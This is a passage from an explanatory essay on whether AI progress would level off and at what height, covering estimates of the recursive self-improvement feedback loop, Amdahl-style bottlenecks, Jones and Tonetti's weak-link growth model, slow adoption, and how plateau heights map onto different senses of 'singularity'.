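Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which they consider easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out slower routes to superintelligence. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right that there will be no explosion, AI could still level off far above human ability after a few decades.

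Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and they expect various kinds of friction to slow growth into an S-curve. But they say nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin for automated AI research, which has only just started.

### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI research has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration. Growth would then keep speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies the strengths of the three links in the loop:

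$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

The return to research measures how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. $\varepsilon_R$ measures how much research effort increases when models improve, and $\varepsilon_C$ measures how much models improve when algorithms do.

Cunningham and colleagues assume a return to research of 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate $\varepsilon_C$ at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each one-point gain in a model's score increases research effort by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

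The estimate of the actual figure compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the three links is about 0.56, well below 1.

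Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People's work is also only one input to research, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold. Both points suggest the loop was even weaker.

But 9% is an average, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the figure for those last four would be about 17% per point, above the threshold.

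The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year. If so, and if inputs still triple each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are now growing much faster than algorithms improve, the return is lower, which raises the threshold.

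More direct measures of AI's contribution are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

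The calculation supports the claim that AI was speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration could already sustain itself. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change at levels that AI hasn't reached. The loop could weaken after passing the threshold or strengthen after falling short of it.

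### Ceilings inside the loop

AI helps more with some parts of AI development than with others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that run out. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, improving that code can at most double the speed.

Another limit comes from the parts that AI can't improve. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them uses to a thousandth. The total falls by just under half. Improving that process further would barely reduce the total until somebody improved the other one.

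Computing power may limit the gains from better algorithms as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which $T$ is the computing power used for training and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

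If $T$ is 1,000, raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 10,000 to a million. Any further increase in $A$ has no effect until developers get more computing power. If $T$ then rises tenfold, the ceiling rises a hundredfold. In this case, automated software research brings the plateau sooner but doesn't raise it, because that takes more chips.

AI could still raise the plateau indirectly by designing better chips or earning the money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in their model but expect them to be slower than the loop through software. Local opposition can also block new data centres, as it did to at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

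The loop might also raise the ceiling for only some abilities. To keep improving itself, AI needs to be good at AI research, much of which consists of optimising things a computer can measure. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" capability, as opposed to the "broad" capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

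A narrow explosion could therefore end in an uneven plateau, as could any progress that depends on checkable answers. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples or keep learning while in use. Self-improvement would then have raised the plateau by removing one of the obstacles to broader ability.

### Would every explosion end at the same height?

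Ord leaves open whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level. If they stall early, the level they reach could depend on where they started and the resources available.

An intelligence explosion that stalls may not have reached a final plateau. Suppose AI systems can improve themselves up to capability level 10, and again from level 20 to level 1,000, but not between 10 and 20. Crossing that gap might require a new kind of training method that AI systems below level 20 couldn't discover. An explosion that starts at level 5 would end at 10, while one that starts at 20 would end at 1,000. If human researchers found the missing method and brought the first system up to 20, it would continue to 1,000 as well.

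Two companies' AI could also level off at different heights because the companies had different amounts of computing power. Under the extreme formula, the AI of the company with ten times as much would level off a hundred times higher. Buying more chips would help the other company catch up, but copying its rival's algorithms wouldn't.

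## At what height would a plateau have the effects of a singularity?

Suppose AI levels off at the lowest height in dispute, where each system is about as capable as a person. Owners could still copy the systems and run them faster, which nobody can do with people. The effects on the world would therefore depend on how capable each system is, how many there are, how fast they run, and how much of the world's work is limited by something other than thinking.

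### Copies and speed at human level

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take.

| Form | What it means |
|---|---|
| Speed | A mind that does everything a human mind can do, but much faster |
| Collective | Many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation |
| Quality | A mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly cleverer |

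AI that levels off at human level cannot become superintelligent by thinking better than people, but it still could by thinking faster or by running as many copies. This would take faster chips or more of them, but not the discovery of how to build a better mind. A program as good as a professional engineer that ran at 50 times human speed would finish a year's work in about a week. A thousand copies could do 50,000 engineer-years of work in a year if someone could divide the work among them.

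A thousand copies of an AI can check a thousand parts of a program at once, but they can't split the work of developing a new theory of physics in the same way. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would fall short of ASI. But they leave open whether such groups could handle most research and development or only a narrow set of tasks. Copies may share blind spots, but AI groups may be easier to manage than human ones, since an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of managers.

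Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. If so, fast copies of human-level researchers might find a way past a human-level plateau.

### How cheap could the work become?

At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade, but part of that growth comes from companies spending more on hardware each year, which can't go on indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues therefore also work out what happens to the cost of a fixed piece of AI work if spending stops growing. Computing per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, and the efficiency of the algorithms that run finished models improves about 3 times. Together that makes 4.5, which they round down to 4. After ten years, a workload that costs \$1 billion today would cost

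$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{10}} \approx \$954$$

| Years from now | Cost of the same work |
|---|---|
| 0 | \$1 billion |
| 2 | \$62.5 million |
| 4 | \$3.9 million |
| 6 | \$244,000 |
| 8 | \$15,300 |
| 10 | \$954 |

The calculation assumes that both trends last for a decade, although researchers have tracked the efficiency of running models for a much shorter time. If the trends stopped after five years, the work would still cost only about \$1 million. Prices have fallen faster than fourfold a year since 2023. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of 5 to 10 times a year and another of 13 times, though some of the decline comes from competition between sellers.

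They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". It needs no further progress at the frontier, only for today's best AI work to become a commodity. One of their examples is the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But the savings may not reach everyone who needs them. More advanced models may use far more computing power per task. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders would both use more AI as it got cheaper, so a defender who relied on last year's model might lose. AI companies might also keep much of the new computing power for their own research.

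In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI systems that could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, based on a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and a 2.5-fold increase in the hardware available to run models. In their example, which starts with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, the AI researchers would match the world's ten million or so human researchers in number after about 17 months, and the whole human population after three and a half years. At a more cautious growth rate of fourfold a year, reaching those numbers would take about three and eight years, respectively.

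### The bottleneck formula

A drug company with a million artificial chemists would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Suppose that a share $s$ of the time a project takes can't be shortened, and that the rest of the work goes $x$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/x}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the work the processors can share. If 10 days of a 100-day project can't be shortened, doing the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster cuts the total to $10 + 0.9 = 10.9$ days, which makes the whole project about 9.2 times faster.

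| Share that can't be sped up | Rest goes 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 999 |

If a fraction $s$ of the work can't be sped up, the work as a whole can't be sped up by more than a factor of $1/s$. When that fraction is a tenth, a machine a hundred times faster than people gives 92% of the speed-up that an infinitely fast machine would, so a plateau ten thousand times higher would make almost no difference. When it is a thousandth, the same increase gets the work done 11 times faster. The height of the plateau therefore matters a great deal in mathematics or programming, and much less in work that is mostly waiting.

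The formula treats $s$ as fixed, but a cleverer researcher may need less of whatever can't be sped up. If better experimental design cut nine-tenths of the waiting in the 100-day project, the limit would rise from a tenfold speed-up to a hundredfold one. Better thinking could therefore still matter after extra speed had stopped helping, and a plateau well above human level might have larger effects than any number of human-level copies.

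### Could science advance a century in a decade?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) partly to ask how long people would still have to wait for results with very capable AI. He pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He suggests asking how much a little more intelligence improves the result when everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. These returns are limited because experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits restrict what people can do, and some things are physically impossible.

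Amodei expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up is much harder than a tenfold one, because each experiment depends on earlier results, and making a century of progress in one year would require too many things to work the first time. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the work as a whole can go at most ten times faster.

Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around the delays over time. Biologists knew of the bacterial DNA sequences behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR from the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to see how to use them. Better ideas would have shortened that wait without faster experiments. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth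 as many. His tenfold figure is an informed guess, not the result of a model, and he runs a company that sells AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model what it would take to fit a century of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, into one decade. Ten times as many researchers wouldn't be enough, because researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year.

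In their conservative scenario, AI does as much research as all human researchers together by the time a shortage of power stops training runs from growing. Although AI doesn't accelerate its own development, algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the hardware for running models doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

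This growth doesn't require any AI system to become smarter than a human researcher, because the estimate counts each gain in efficiency as more copies of a system with the same ability. A plateau in ability would therefore be compatible with all 300 years, but it would have to be at the level of a working scientist. A median person can't do most research, and even a billion copies of one couldn't do the work of a physics department.

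MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which a model that counts only thinking leaves out. The increase in their conservative scenario is a thousand times that. But the 10,000-fold adjustment assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is impossible under the bottleneck formula with a fixed $s$.

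They reply that $s$ wouldn't stay fixed. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of work on choosing the best experiments to run. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually staff them. They also argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if particle physics made no progress.

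The overall speed-up depends heavily on whether progress follows the average across fields or is limited by the slowest one. Suppose nine fields out of ten advance a hundred times faster and the tenth doesn't speed up at all. The average speed-up is about 90 times. But if a new product needs an equal amount of work from each of the ten fields, one after another, it arrives only 9.2 times sooner. Discoveries that are useful on their own would speed up by about the average, while a new medicine or power station would be closer to 9.2 times.

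*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, reports that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged. The model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which is why it requires a 600-fold increase. The American increase was far smaller, so it doesn't contradict their forecast, but it does show that more research need not produce visibly faster growth.

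### Weak links in the economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains the Baumol effect. Factories have made televisions much cheaper, but televisions can't replace nurses or teachers. Services that are hard to make more efficient therefore take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. In slides from a talk on AI published by the Hoover Institution (2025), Charles Jones treats AI as a continuation of the automation that began with looms and steam engines, and warns that the Baumol effect may limit AI too.

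Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model of growth. If $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If the economy had unlimited amounts of every task but one, output would equal the amount of that one task, which they call a weak link.

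The formula is easiest to follow when $\sigma$ is 0.5, because it then becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + \dots}$$

If an economy does one unit of each of ten tasks, output is 0.1. If machines then do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises to 1, a tenfold gain, which matches the bottleneck formula when $s$ is 10%. If software is one of 50 equally important tasks, unlimited software makes the economy only 2% richer.

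But workers can change tasks. If ten workers each did one task at the start, the nine who lost their tasks to machines could join the tenth. Ten times as much of the last task would then get done, and output would be 100 times its starting level. Very large gains in output are therefore possible despite weak links, provided that displaced workers can do the remaining work.

Jones's main historical evidence is computers. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. The Conversable Economist post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes his argument to mean that AI could advance very fast while adding only modestly to growth in the medium term.

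Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with continued improvements to the machines they already used. Most growth therefore came from giving machines more kinds of work, which suggests that the range of tasks AI can do at a plateau may matter more than how well it does them. AI that matched people at every task would remove the weak links that would remain if AI were a million times better than people at only half of them.

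In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Infinite income requires machines that improve without limit, so a plateau in what machines can do would presumably end the explosion at some finite income.

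The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool which tasks firms had automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100. These figures may describe a different scenario from the one that ends in 2060, but the wide spread of dates is a reason not to rely on any of them.

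Some critics accept weak links but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a fastest scenario in which growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. At 13%, an economy doubles in less than six years, and at 30% in less than three. Fitting a century of 2% growth into a decade would take about 22% a year.

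Robots are central to this disagreement because many of the tasks AI can't yet do are physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots. In the past, more machines always needed more people to work with them. If robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, the stock of machines could keep doubling without more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", but they expect that better AI will solve most of the problem of controlling robots and that mass production will bring down their cost.

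### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from people and organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which has its own speed limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they expect adoption to take decades. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades.

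They also warn that counting users can exaggerate how far a technology has spread. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, and hospitals take another ten to approve and adopt it. By the bottleneck formula, if AI cut development to a day, patients would get the treatment only about twice as fast. A superintelligence couldn't get it to them much faster unless it also changed how hospitals approve and adopt treatments.

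Genewein and colleagues describe how competition pushes in the other direction. Companies and countries that adopt a powerful technology tend to outcompete those that don't, so rivalry favours adoption whether or not it makes people better off. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. But Genewein and colleagues also think that accidents or a public backlash could lead governments to restrict AI.

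Slow adoption delays the effects of a high plateau but doesn't prevent them. If a superintelligence's inventions took 60 years to spread, the world might still change beyond recognition, but the change wouldn't seem sudden to the people living through it.

### Higher output or faster growth?

A new technology can raise the level of output once, or it can make output grow faster permanently. The table compares both with an economy that grows at 2% a year. In the middle column, output rises an extra tenfold over the first 20 years, and growth then returns to 2%. In the last column, growth doubles to 4% permanently. All three economies start with an output of 1.

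| Year | 2% growth | One-off tenfold gain | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 27 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 72 | 51 |
| 200 | 52 | 525 | 2,551 |

The one-off gain requires growth of about 14% a year for two decades. An observer halfway through might think growth had accelerated permanently. The economy with the doubled growth rate would take about 119 years to catch up, so the one-off gain would be the larger change for anyone alive at the start.

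If AI levelled off, the world wouldn't have to stop growing. Jones's 1995 research equation, applied to technology in general, shows why. Its percentage growth rate is $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers. That rate can stay constant only if $L^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ grow at the same pace, which gives

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of technology and $n$ is the growth rate of the research workforce. Each researcher's ability affects the level of technology but doesn't appear in this formula. If $\lambda/\beta$ is one half, a workforce that grows by 4% a year supports 2% annual growth in technology, and a workforce of AI copies that grows by 40% a year supports 20%, even if the copies never become more capable.

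A plateau in AI ability could still allow a long boom, but 20% growth would last only while companies kept adding chips or making models cheaper to run. Once the number of AI researchers stopped rising, technology would still advance, but more and more slowly as ideas got harder to find.

### Danger without an explosion

Many worries about a singularity are worries about speed. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up of AI research, without an explosion, would bring many of the dangers people associate with one. Research that makes AI more capable might speed up more than safety research or public debate. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which makes it more likely that one company or country wins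 outright.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by squeezing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Because people wouldn't think any faster, it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

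Because of weak links, AI could cause harm before it brings benefits. Jones (2026) notes in the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. For this kind of danger, the level at which AI plateaus in one skill may matter more than how many skills reach that level.

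### Plateau heights and the senses of "singularity"

A plateau at any height rules out infinite ability, but the other effects of a singularity don't depend on height alone. Whether there is an intelligence explosion also depends on how AI reached the plateau, since people could reach the same level through slow work. Greater speed alone wouldn't make the future unforeseeable in Vinge's sense. Kurzweil's rupture depends on how quickly the effects of AI spread. An AI only as good as the best experts might cause one if it were joined to capable robots, while a far more intelligent system might not if slow experiments and cautious buyers delayed its effects.

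| Plateau height | Infinite ability | Intelligence explosion | Unforeseeable future | Rupture in history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | No | No, though the number of systems could explode | Doubtful | Possible if AI and robots can do nearly every task |
| Best expert in every field | No | Only for groups of systems | Possible for large, fast groups | Possible, especially if research needs few experiments |
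| Better than a large expert organisation | No | Yes, if AI did most of the improving | Yes | Yes, unless bottlenecks or slow adoption prevent it |
| Far beyond any organisation | No | Yes, if AI did most of the improving | Yes | Yes, with the same exceptions, though such a system might find ways around more of them |
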